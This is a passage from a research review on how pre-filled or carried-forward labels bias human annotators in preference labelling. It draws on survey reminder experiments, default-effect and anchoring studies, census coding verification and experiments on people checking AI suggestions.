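People with complicated benefit histories were more likely to accept a false reminder. Of those who had been on the benefit at least twice in the year around the earlier interview, 84.4% accepted it, compared with 60.4% of the rest. A false reminder was also evidently harder to reject if it had recently been true. The acceptance rate was 80.4% when payments had stopped one to three months before the earlier interview, but 48.2% when they had stopped at least 14 months before.

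Signs of low motivation did not predict acceptance. People whom interviewers judged uninterested accepted the reminder about as often as others, as did people who often rounded figures, skipped questions or gave the same response to a whole set of items. Education and age made no clear difference either. These measures are crude, and a study of 280 households could easily miss a modest effect, but the results suggest that inattention was not the main cause.

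Most people who accepted the false reminder still reported their current benefit status correctly. The error rate was 12.0% (21 of 175), compared with 1.0% (1 of 100) among those who had disputed the reminder. Someone could accept that payments had continued past the last interview and still correctly say that they had since stopped. Nine of the 22 errors were failures to report a current benefit, which a reminder that the household was receiving it would not be expected to cause.

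The difference between 12.0% and 1.0% does not isolate the effect of accepting the reminder. Everyone in this comparison had received a false reminder, but those who accepted it tended to have more complicated histories and might have made more mistakes about their current status anyway.

Annotators may correct a wrong default more often than the 35.7% of people who disputed the false reminder, since many of the others still reported their current situation correctly. But the survey asked them what had happened since the last interview. An annotator who accepts a carried-forward score normally gets no such question, and the old score becomes the new label.

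A similar mistake occurred in the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. Alison Aughinbaugh and Rosella Gardecki described it in an unpublished 2008 paper, *Assessing Acquiescence among Participants in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997*, which Eggs and Jäckle summarise. The survey program reminded people of what they had said about a welfare benefit in the interview before last, not the most recent one. For 610 people, the reminder contradicted their most recent answer, but only about a third corrected it.

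Aughinbaugh and Gardecki had no records of who had actually received the benefit, so some people may have been right to accept the older answer because their answer in the most recent interview was wrong. Unlike in the German study, ability seemed to matter. People with higher scores on an intelligence measure were more likely to correct the reminder, as were those whom interviewers rated as more honest.

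Both groups had recently reported receiving the benefit or could plausibly have received it. Eggs and Jäckle expect acceptance to be much lower in the general population, where a reminder about welfare payments would often seem absurd. They also think the advantages of reminders probably outweigh the harm. They cite an experiment by Lynn and colleagues (2012) in which reminders substantially reduced failures to report benefits without increasing false reports of receiving them.

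### Comparing true reminders with official records

Most reminders accurately repeat what a person said before. Jäckle and Eckman tested such reminders in three randomised experiments. Two ran in the UK's Innovation Panel, a survey for testing research methods, with 1,299 people in 2010 and 474 in 2014. The third was a German telephone survey in which 1,325 people completed a second interview about a year after the first.

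Across the three experiments, interviewers used five forms of question after the reminder:

- "Is this still the case?"
- "Has this changed?"
- "Is this still the case or has it changed?"
- The same choice with "changed" first.
- The original question again, in full.

The German experiment included all of these except the fourth, and added a group that received no reminder, which reported the most change. Among people who were reminded, those who then heard the original question reported significantly more change than those asked only whether their old answer still held.

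Repeating the original question is similar to showing annotators an earlier verdict beside an empty field. The German result suggests that this layout would weaken the earlier verdict's influence without removing it. It does not show that the labels would be better, because the extra changes could be false.

To measure accuracy, Jäckle and Eckman compared the German answers with government records of employment and benefits. Answers and records agreed on whether a change had occurred for 85.4% of items, with no significant difference between the wordings, including the one without a reminder. The results were less uniform when the items were separated by whether the records showed a change.

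| Status in the two interviews, according to records | What people reported | Difference between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| No, then no | Correct for 94–95% of items | None detected |
| No, then yes | Most often "yes" both times | None detected |
| Yes, then no | Usually correct, but "no" both times for over 30% | None detected |
| Yes, then yes | Correct for over 70% | "Still" and "changed" questions did better than no reminder |

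The reminders helped when a job or benefit had continued. Without a reminder, people more often failed to mention it the second time, which made it look as if it had ended. In preference labelling, reminders would similarly reduce accidental reversals of verdicts that still hold, although this is an inference from a different task.

People often missed real changes, whichever question they heard. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this because changes were rare. The records showed a change in only 541 of the 5,638 cases in this comparison, so a form that always recorded "no change" would have been right about 90% of the time while missing every change. For the same reason, overall agreement would be a poor test of a default in annotation.

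The reminders do not seem to have caused most of the missed changes, which usually began with a wrong answer in the first interview. If someone wrongly said they were receiving a benefit and then started to receive it, their two answers would match and the change would not show up. This happened about as often without reminders. However, there were only about 50 cases of each type of change per wording, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Some mismatches may also come from gaps in the records, since the employment database leaves out the self-employed and civil servants.

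Jäckle and Eckman recommend asking "Is this still the case?" They found no evidence that people used reminders to satisfice, which means giving an acceptable answer with less effort than the best answer would need. They report the same conclusion in the 2019 journal version.

The British results give one reason to avoid "Has this changed?" Al Baghal analysed 7,152 answers to questions with reminders in the Innovation Panel, including those from Jäckle and Eckman's 2010 experiment. People initially reported a change in 807 cases, but in 264 of those cases they then gave the same answer as before, or nearly the same number of working hours. Three-quarters of these 264 cases came from face-to-face interviews that used "Has that changed?" On the web, the wording did not significantly affect how often people initially reported a change. Annotators usually work without an interviewer, so the web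 result is probably more relevant to them.

### Consistent answers that are no more accurate

Reminders can make answers more consistent without improving them. Conrad and colleagues showed this in an experiment where they knew the right answers. Each week for six weeks, they sent people a questionnaire that asked whether their household had spent more or less than certain amounts on items such as milk or public transport. After the third and sixth weeks, the participants came to a laboratory and tried to recall the amounts in the questionnaires. At the second visit, the researchers reminded 20 participants of their answers for week three, but not the other 15.

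Participants who got reminders recalled the exact amount 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the others. For amounts that had not changed over the six weeks, the reminders reduced false change between the two visits. But the reminders were people's own earlier answers, which were mostly wrong, so those who stayed close to them carried their earlier errors into the second visit and became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

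This was a severe test with only 35 participants, and the amounts meant little to them. Reminding people of their job, or of a verdict they reached after careful reading, should help more. Conrad and colleagues also point out that people can start from a wrong figure and still report the direction of change correctly.

That possibility matters for reward models trained on comparisons. Suppose the first of two responses deserves a 3 but received a 4, and the second deserves a 2. An annotator who sees the 4 and lowers it to 3 for the second response gets both scores wrong but the preference right. These errors do no harm if the developer compares only these two responses, but they could if the developer also compares them with a third response scored separately.

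Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014), in *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures*, also studied amounts, using income reports from four rounds of a Dutch panel survey. They tested proactive and reactive reminders and used a statistical model to separate real changes in income from reporting errors. They found some risk to data quality from proactive reminders but not from reactive ones. According to Al Baghal's description of their results, errors in successive rounds were more strongly correlated when the reminder came before the respondent answered.

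The type of answer may partly explain why these two studies are less favourable than the German one. Jäckle and Eckman checked whether people had a certain kind of job or benefit, which most respondents know. The other two studies concerned amounts, which are harder to recall exactly and offer many wrong answers close to the right one. Survey organisations seem to allow for this. According to Jäckle and Eckman, they more often use proactive reminders for questions with fixed options and reactive reminders for numbers. If the same distinction applies to annotation, carrying forward a score on a long scale is riskier than carrying forward a choice between two responses.

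### From facts to preferences

Two of the questions in Al Baghal's study were about attitudes, which are closer to preferences than benefits or occupations are. People rated their general health on a five-point scale from poor to excellent, and said whether they would prefer to stay in their present home or move. The other questions were about facts such as working hours, how people travelled to work and whether they were self-employed.

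When interviewers asked the questions without reminders in two successive rounds, 22.6% of the answers changed. With reminders, people initially reported a change in 11.3% of answers. The two figures come from different rounds, not randomly assigned groups, so some of the difference could have other causes. They also combine attitudes with facts, so they don't show how much the reminders affected attitudes alone.

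Once people had heard a reminder, they reported changes in attitudes about as often as changes in facts. When interviewers asked "Is that still the case?", the initial rates were 8.8% for attitudes and 8.4% for facts. When they asked "Has that changed?", both rates were 17.2%. The difference between attitudes and facts was significant only when interviewers offered both options with "changed" first, which produced rates of 11.8% for attitudes and 7.8% for facts.

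Al Baghal notes that people are more likely to form an attitude when asked about it than to retrieve a stored answer, as they would for a fact about their lives, so one might have expected attitudes to change more. The similar rates could mean that health ratings and wishes to move are fairly stable once a reminder removes some of the noise. They could also mean that the reminder led people to keep an earlier answer they would no longer have given. The survey answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

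Researchers can check answers about benefits against official payment records and count how many changes people missed and how many they invented. No comparable record exists of whether someone would rather move house. A later move would be weak evidence, because people can't always move when they want to and sometimes move when they would rather stay. Even a medical examination could not show that a person was wrong to call their health "good" instead of "very good", since the question asks for the person's own assessment.

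Preferences between two chatbot responses pose the same problem. A developer can check each response's facts or run its code, but no outside record can settle a choice that depends on tone or on how much detail is welcome.

The tasks also make different demands on people. The German benefit recipients had to remember their past, and those with the most to remember were the most likely to accept a false reminder. Annotators can reread both responses, which should make a wrong default easier to detect. But they have to choose to reread, and they may judge many pairs in a day. Panel members usually answer a given question only once a year, and they know the subject firsthand.

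The reminders in these surveys were about respondents' own jobs, benefits or health, which usually stay the same between interviews. The survey evidence therefore applies best to verdicts carried over to a lightly edited response. It gives no reason to trust a score carried over to an unrelated response.

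## Why people leave an earlier answer standing

The usual explanation for stale labels is that annotators are saving effort. Each step of the argument is plausible, but the premises are only partly true and don't fully support the conclusion. The reasoning is that judging two responses properly is hard work, people avoid hard work when they can, and the default is the easiest answer a developer will accept, so annotators leave it in place even when it no longer fits.

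A default saves only some of the effort of judging. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) separate the physical effort of responding from the effort of working out what one wants. A pre-selected answer saves the annotator a click or two. They still have to read the responses unless they decide to skip them, which they could also do on an empty form by choosing the longer response or the one on the left.

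The idea that people dislike mental effort is old in psychology. Kool (2010) cites earlier writers who described people as "lazy organisms" with a "drive for cognitive economy". But one passage Kool quotes makes an exception for "the area of our most intense interests", and annotators vary in how much they care about the work.

People also keep defaults they find barely acceptable. According to Carnegie Mellon University, when a court made the company Suntasia let its subscribers choose whether to continue, 99.8% of those whose subscriptions would lapse by default let them lapse, but only 36.4% of those who had to act to cancel did so. If the two groups were alike, most people in the second group went on paying for something they didn't want. Some may never have read the notice, and so never weighed the effort of cancelling against the money.

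Even if all the premises are true, the default is not necessarily the cause of careless labels, because annotators who don't read will also produce them on an empty form. With a default, their errors tend to repeat the earlier answer instead of varying.

### Satisficing

Jon Krosnick introduced the idea of satisficing to survey research in 1991. An annotator who satisfices might skim both responses for an obvious flaw and keep the default if they find none, or submit the form without reading anything.

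According to *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions*, satisficing is more likely when a question is difficult, and less likely when people have more cognitive skill or more motivation to think carefully. A question can be difficult because it is hard to understand, requires a demanding search of memory, or involves information that is hard to combine into one judgment. Preference labeling is often difficult for the last reason. If one response gets a date wrong and the other ignores half the question, the annotator has to decide which fault matters more.

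An experiment on labelling tweets fits this account, although it did not involve carried answers. Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to different forms for labelling hate speech and offensive language. As Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, annotators reported more of both when they answered on two screens than when they gave all the labels on one. Models trained on the two-screen labels also performed better on several measures.

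Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that, across five versions of an annotation form, the share of labels marking offensive language ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share marking hate speech from 27% to 34%. When both labels appear on a single screen, an unticked box works rather like a default, because an annotator who ticks one label and moves on has also recorded "no" for the other, perhaps without considering it.

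Satisficing doesn't explain every case in which people favour a starting point. Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, review research on people's tendency to choose options near the beginning of a scale, which appears among people at low risk of satisficing as well as those at high risk. Similarly, signs of low motivation did not predict who accepted a false reminder in the German benefits survey.

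### Acquiescence and motivated misreporting

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes" to a question regardless of its content. People may do this to save effort, but also out of politeness or deference.

The evidence from Yan and colleagues' own experiment is weak. They put the same 15 questions to members of a Dutch panel twice, about a month apart, and randomised which end of the scale came first. In the first round, people chose "totally agree" somewhat more often when it came first, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and they found no significant difference in the second round.

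Acquiescence favours a carried label only if "yes" means keeping it. An annotator who tends to agree will keep the label when asked "Is this still right?" but may change it when asked "Does this need changing?" Acquiescence may have produced the spurious changes reported by the British panel members who said "yes" to "Has that changed?" and then repeated their old answer.

Motivated misreporting means deliberately giving a wrong answer to avoid extra questions. Kreuter and colleagues (2011) demonstrated it by varying when follow-up questions appeared. Some people got the follow-ups right after each "yes" and could learn that a "yes" led to more questions, while others answered all the yes/no questions first. The first group said "yes" less often.

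Annotation forms can create the same incentive. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that annotators who reject a suggested label are asked for the correct one. In an example from Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, an AI system reads an emissions figure as 523 when the table shows 533. An annotator who agrees is finished, but one who disagrees has to enter the right number. A preference form would create a similar incentive if it required a written reason for changing a verdict but not for keeping it. Annotators could then knowingly leave a stale label in place. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter treat as an open question whether these problems affect labels as they do surveys.

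### Anchoring

Annotators who read everything and try to answer well can still give an answer that is too close to the earlier one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment on anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose number was 10, and 45 among those whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

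Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little. Suppose an annotator thinks a response deserves a 2 or a 3, and the form opens with 5 selected. The annotator moves down the scale and stops at 3, the first rating that seems reasonable. If the form had opened with 1 selected, the same annotator would have stopped at 2.

According to Yan and colleagues, research has found stronger anchoring when the starting point seems relevant and plausible, and when people lack the knowledge a question requires. An earlier verdict on a similar response is far more relevant than a number from a wheel, so it may well be a stronger anchor.

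Anchoring and satisficing are hard to tell apart because both draw answers towards the starting point. In Yan and colleagues' first round, answers expressed from 0 to 1 averaged 0.567 when the response scale began at the high end and 0.551 when it began at the low end, a difference of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared with seven-point scales but not five-point ones. The researchers took this as a sign of satisficing, since longer scales are harder to process. But the direction of the scale did not affect the reliability or validity of the answers, which they took as a sign of anchoring, since satisficing should make answers worse. They could not say which mechanism was responsible.

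### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

A default effect occurs when people choose an option more often because it is what they get if they do nothing. Dinner and colleagues tested three explanations. Choosing the default may take less effort. People may also read it as a recommendation (implied endorsement), or treat it as something they already have and use it as the reference point for judging what they would gain or lose by switching.

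The researchers asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with either cheap incandescent bulbs or expensive, efficient fluorescent ones, and would swap them for the other type without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were. People who said they had chosen the easier option, or the one the contractor seemed to want, were no more likely to have kept the default.

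In the second experiment, the researchers timed 126 people. The faster half kept the default 56.9% of the time and the slower half 62.3%, a difference that was not significant. People who said they had chosen the easier option were more likely to have kept the default this time, but this was no longer true when the analysis included the reasons they had thought of.

Those reasons predicted people's choices much better. People tended to think of the default's advantages first and to list more of them. In the third experiment, the researchers controlled which option people listed reasons for first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people began with reasons for it, but by only 7 points, which was not significant, when they began with reasons for the alternative. An annotator whose form opens with A selected might likewise look for A's merits first and give B less thought.

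Effort could hardly have mattered in these experiments, because the bulbs were imaginary and switching took almost none. Endorsement may also matter more to annotators than to participants imagining themselves as homeowners, because annotators work for the developer and might take a pre-selected verdict as the answer the developer wants.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 default studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people choosing an option. The effect was larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as a reference point for judging other options. It varied widely across studies, and in two of them, making an option the default made people less likely to choose it.

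The average may be too high if studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of experiments on "nudges", which steer people's choices without restricting them. After correcting for this bias, they found no evidence of an average effect. The collection included many techniques besides defaults, and its results varied enough that some nudges may still work. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason not to assume an effect of 0.68 in annotation, though it doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

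Practice may weaken default effects. *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?* reports an experiment in which people made repeated insurance choices. The status quo influenced their first choice, but the differences between groups were no longer significant in the second and third rounds. Annotators repeat their task far more often, although each pair requires a new decision.

Defaults may have a stronger effect when a judgment is difficult. Fleming, Thomas and Dolan (2010), in *Overcoming Status Quo Bias in the Human Brain*, gave people a visual task in which one answer was the default. People favoured the default when the judgment was hard but not when it was easy. Because the task had right answers, the researchers could also show that the default made people less accurate, since they made more errors when they accepted it.

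### Changes that annotators don't notice

Even a hard-working annotator may leave a stale label if they don't notice that a response has changed, because the default looks right. Similarly, most people in Wu's swapped-choice experiment didn't notice that they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

People are particularly likely to miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who repeatedly find nothing spend less and less time searching.

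Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects, and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 10% of the tools without the key and 4% with it. When only 2% of the images did, they missed 31% without it and 10% with it. Many had evidently seen the tool just after pressing the key for "absent". Annotators who submit pre-filled forms in quick succession could make the same mistake, and a way to reopen the last item would let them fix it.

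The groups were small, and other attempts to reduce these misses have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. Misses can be very common when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

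People also seem to need more evidence before they report a rare target. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. But in prevalence-induced concept change, people can widen a category as its members become scarce, so annotators who rarely see a real change might begin to count trivial edits as real changes.

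How well this applies to annotation probably depends on how fast annotators work. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment averaged less than three seconds per image. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study that found rarity did not significantly affect their accuracy. Annotators who spend several minutes comparing two responses may resemble radiologists, while those who confirm a pre-filled verdict every few seconds are closer to baggage screeners.

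Even when people miss many rare changes, a default can still be more accurate than an empty form. In the two-answer model described earlier, the break-even detection rate falls from 70% when the right answer changes on half the items to about 4.5% when it changes on one in a hundred. Wolfe's participants found 93% of frequent targets and 70% of rare ones, so their detection rate fell much less than the break-even rate. But the rare changes might be the ones the developer most needs to know about, such as when a new model version starts giving dangerous advice.

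### Response inertia

Response inertia is the tendency to repeat an earlier answer more often than the items warrant. It can come from the form, which displays the old answer, or from the annotator's habit of repeating the last choice. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* examines defaults that people develop themselves over repeated choices, which can exist without an interface displaying them.

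A comparison with an empty form can separate the effect of the display from annotators' own habits. Suppose "left" is the correct answer for half the items, in random order, so accurate annotators would repeat the previous answer 50% of the time. If annotators with an empty form repeat it 56% of the time, their own habits account for 6 percentage points. If the figure rises to 70% when the form carries the last answer forward, the display accounts for another 14 points.

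Some people repeat an answer even when the form does nothing to encourage it. In Yan and colleagues' first round, 4% to 5% of people gave the same answer to every question in at least one of two sets, although each question had its own screen. An earlier item can also make the next answer more different. As Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out, a very hateful post may make the next one seem milder than it would alone.

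Web surveys can test whether people leave an answer where the form put it, because a slider usually has to start somewhere. *Where Should I Start?* reports four experiments with between 490 and 3,744 participants. On 101-point scales, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started there. On 7-point and 21-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect on answers, and people took about as long to respond wherever the slider started. This suggests that a default matters more when people are unsure of the exact number they want.

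In *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015) used a form that did not record an untouched slider as an answer. They randomised the slider's starting position among 3,598 people and told them to click the handle if they agreed with where it stood. On five-point scales, people whose slider started in the middle chose the middle option about 85% less often than the other groups and left far more questions unanswered. Many of them probably wanted the middle option, saw the handle already there and moved on. If they had skipped questions at random, the middle option would have kept its share of the remaining answers. A form that records untouched defaults would have captured these answers, but it would also have counted every skipped question as agreement with the default.

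The closest parallel to a carry-forward default is an experiment from the polling firm Harris, described in Gosney (2024), *Slider-scale Initiation Point, Post-stimulus*. People rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to shop with a brand, learned that it would donate 5% of purchases to a non-profit, and then answered again. For the second rating, the slider started at zero for 5,719 people and at their own earlier answer for 5,750.

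The average rose by 3.99 points in the group that started from the earlier rating, compared with 3.38 in the group that started at zero, which suggests that the earlier answer did not hold people back. Ratings of how likely people were to recommend the brand also rose more in the first of these groups, by 3.50 points compared with 2.90. Gosney found neither design clearly better, but reports less noise in the answers that started from the earlier rating.

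This is evidence against strong under-updating, but a slider that starts at zero is not equivalent to a blank form. It may pull answers down, so people who started from their earlier answer could have adjusted too little and still ended up higher than people who started at zero. Averages also can't show how many people left the slider where it was. The news about the donation was brief and obvious, whereas an annotator may have to find a changed sentence in a long response.

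### What each cause predicts

The table shows how each cause should affect the share of wrong defaults that annotators leave in place. The entries are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Cause | Correction costs more | Pay depends on accuracy | Items get harder | Changes get rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | More left | Fewer left | More left | More left, since checking seldom pays |
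| Acquiescence | Little effect | Little effect | More left if agreeing is a shortcut | Little effect |
| Motivated misreporting | Many more left | Fewer left if errors are likely to come to light | More left if corrections take longer | Little effect |
| Anchoring | Little effect | Little effect | More left or only partly corrected | Little effect |
| Implied endorsement | Little effect | Unclear, since the default may look like the answer that pays | More left | More left, as trust in the default grows |
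| Reference point | Little effect | Little effect | More left | Little effect |
| Failure to notice | Little effect | Fewer left if annotators look longer | More left | More left |
| Habit of repeating | Little effect | Fewer left | More left | More left if the habit strengthens |

There is good evidence that people are more likely to keep an existing answer when the question is difficult. Fleming and colleagues found this effect in a visual task, and in the German panel, people with complicated benefit histories were more likely to accept a false reminder. These findings do little to identify the cause, because nearly every explanation predicts them.

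The evidence on rare changes comes from studies of visual search. None of the panel experiments varied how often people's circumstances changed. In Jäckle and Eckman's comparison with official records, people missed real changes about as often with a reminder as without one.

Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect that Tversky and Kahneman found. A bonus might not have helped the German panel members either, since they did not seem to lack motivation. Annotators who can reread the responses have more to gain from trying harder.

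The effort needed to correct an answer separates the causes best, because only satisficing and motivated misreporting predict that this effort has a clear effect. The Suntasia subscribers fit this prediction, although inattention may explain part of their behaviour. In an annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues (2026), people who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions.

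## How annotators treat labels that are already filled in

Statistical offices faced this problem long before anyone trained a reward model, because they had clerks check codes that other clerks had assigned. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first code and changes it only if it looks wrong. In independent verification, a second clerk codes the same answer without seeing the first code, and the office compares the two.

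Dependent verification works much like a carry-forward default, because the first code stands if the checker does nothing. According to Lyberg, checkers often leave wrong codes in place, and Statistics Sweden used 50% as a rule of thumb for the share of errors they miss.

### Checking codes in the Swedish census

A 1967 study measured how well this kind of checking had worked in Sweden's 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders separately recoded a sample of forms that checkers had already reviewed. The researchers treated the code that at least two coders chose as correct, and an expert decided when all three differed. The researchers then compared these codes with the original ones and with those that remained after checking.

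The easiest item was a person's relationship to the head of the household. The skilled coders disagreed on only 5 of 1,152 cases, and checking cut the original coders' errors from 19 to 9, or by 53%. Industry was much harder. The skilled coders all agreed in only 86% of cases, and checking cut errors from 80 to 53, or by 34%.

These are net figures, since a checker who replaced a right code with a wrong one would have added to the second count. Lyberg also warns that they probably understate how well the checking worked. Some of the "errors" were codes that one of the three skilled coders had also chosen, so a checker who left them alone may have been right.

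Checkers removed a smaller share of the errors on the item where errors were most common. This weakens the earlier argument for using defaults on hard comparisons, which assumed that annotators catch wrong defaults equally often on easy and hard items.

Lyberg concludes that the more accurate coders should label first and the less accurate ones should check, an idea that managers resisted. Suppose one group of coders makes errors on 20% of items and another on 10%, and any checker catches half the errors. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10% of the codes remain wrong. If they swap roles, only 5% do. For a carry-forward default, this suggests that the care taken over the first judgment may matter more than the skill of the person who later confirms it. The example assumes that all checkers catch the same share of errors, which may be too simple.

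Independent verification avoids the first code's influence. A common version uses two coders and brings in a third only when they disagree. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which the majority's code was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. However, two coders who have missed a new instruction can outvote one who has read it. Independent verification is also slower and more expensive, but by 1986 it had largely replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) describes the same trade-off.

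### Correcting an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a modern form of dependent verification. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

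They randomly varied three things:

- Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong and three were correct.

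The extra work of entering the right figure made participants more willing to accept the one already filled in. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for time spent, attitudes to AI and demographics.

Seeing three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make participants noticeably more suspicious later. Beck and colleagues suggest that they may have judged each figure on its own, or may have held views about AI that a few examples couldn't change. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been doing their best.

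Attitudes to AI did predict performance. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more of the wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views.

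The results for effort and attitudes probably depend on how many of the figures were wrong. Suspicion helped when four of the seven tables contained errors. If a default is right 95% of the time, an annotator who questions everything has many more chances to spoil a good label than to fix a bad one. In that setting, making corrections laborious could even raise overall accuracy, while hiding more of the few changes that occurred.

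The kind of error mattered more than any of the three experimental factors. Participants caught 82% of the errors where the researchers had altered a digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to detect. On another table, the figure was correct, but participants needed to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it.

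In preference labelling, annotators would probably notice a default that selected a garbled response, but they might easily miss one that selected a fluent response that broke a guideline on page six of their instructions. This is an inference from a task with factual answers, but errors in preference labels seem likely to differ in the same way in how hard they are to notice.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy. Participants had to click "correct" to accept a figure. Annotators might miss more errors with a carry-forward default that requires no such click.

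### From detection rates to error rates

The two-answer model described earlier depends on how often annotators correct a wrong default, and these studies provide several possible rates. The table shows what each rate would imply for a long series of items, assuming that every form opens with the previous label, the right answer changes on one item in five, and annotators never change a correct default. Missed mistakes carry over to later items, so the share of wrong labels can exceed the share of items on which the answer changed. For example, at the detection rate for industry codes, if the first label was right, about 13% of labels would be wrong on the second item, and the share would then climb to about 22%.

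| Type of error | Share corrected | Wrong labels late in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digit (Beck and colleagues) | 82% | 4% |
| Wrong year or category (Beck and colleagues) | 77% | 5% |
| Household relationship (Lyberg) | 53% | 13% |
| Industry (Lyberg) | 34% | 22% |
| Breach of the task's rules (Beck and colleagues) | 31% | 24% |

The earlier example assumed that annotators with an empty form would be wrong 15% of the time, which is close to the original coders' 14.6% error rate for industry. For industry, a default would lead to slightly fewer errors than an empty form on the second item (13%), but more over a long series (22%). For household relationships, the original coders were wrong less than 2% of the time, so a default would lead to more errors than an empty form from the second item on, despite the better detection rate.

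Needless changes also make the default look worse in the other rows. If annotators rejected one correct default in ten, the error rate for altered digits would rise from 4% to 12%. The table is only a rough guide for preference labels, because none of its rates comes from a choice between two responses.

### Comparisons with unassisted work

Other experiments have included people who worked without suggestions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI model. On claims the model had got wrong, they did worse than unassisted people when they saw the model's verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence. This finding is directly relevant to how annotation tools present defaults, since some, including Argilla, can display a model's confidence beside a suggested label.

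Showing people two contrasting model outputs seemed to reduce this over-reliance. This approach might work well in preference labelling, where a form could present the case for each response instead of a single verdict. But the accuracy results covered only claims where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and people may respond differently when a model is more confident and more often right.

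*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) is more encouraging. Students labelled tweets with the help of a model's suggestions and corrected many of the suggestions, including 99 that they changed from "comment" to "unrelated". The paper concludes that the students seemed fairly resistant to the model's errors. However, the number of corrections doesn't show how many errors they missed. If the model made many mistakes, they could have corrected hundreds and still missed most of them.

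### Suggestions for subjective labels

Many preferences depend on judgment and, unlike an emissions figure, are not simply right or wrong. Experiments with subjective labels are therefore a closer guide to how a default might affect preference labelling.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators could apply any of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt.

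The researchers compared four forms. The first had no suggestions. The second listed themes suggested by the language model GPT-4 below the excerpt, and the third did the same but told annotators that the suggestions came from AI. In the fourth, the suggested themes were already highlighted among the possible answers. The paper also calls these labels "pre-filled", which makes this form the closest of the four to a carry-forward default, although it would not be one if annotators still had to click the highlighted themes to select them.

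The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the theme | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest with the highlighted form, at 38%. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, also had a strong effect. When annotators saw its themes, a majority chose 65% of them.

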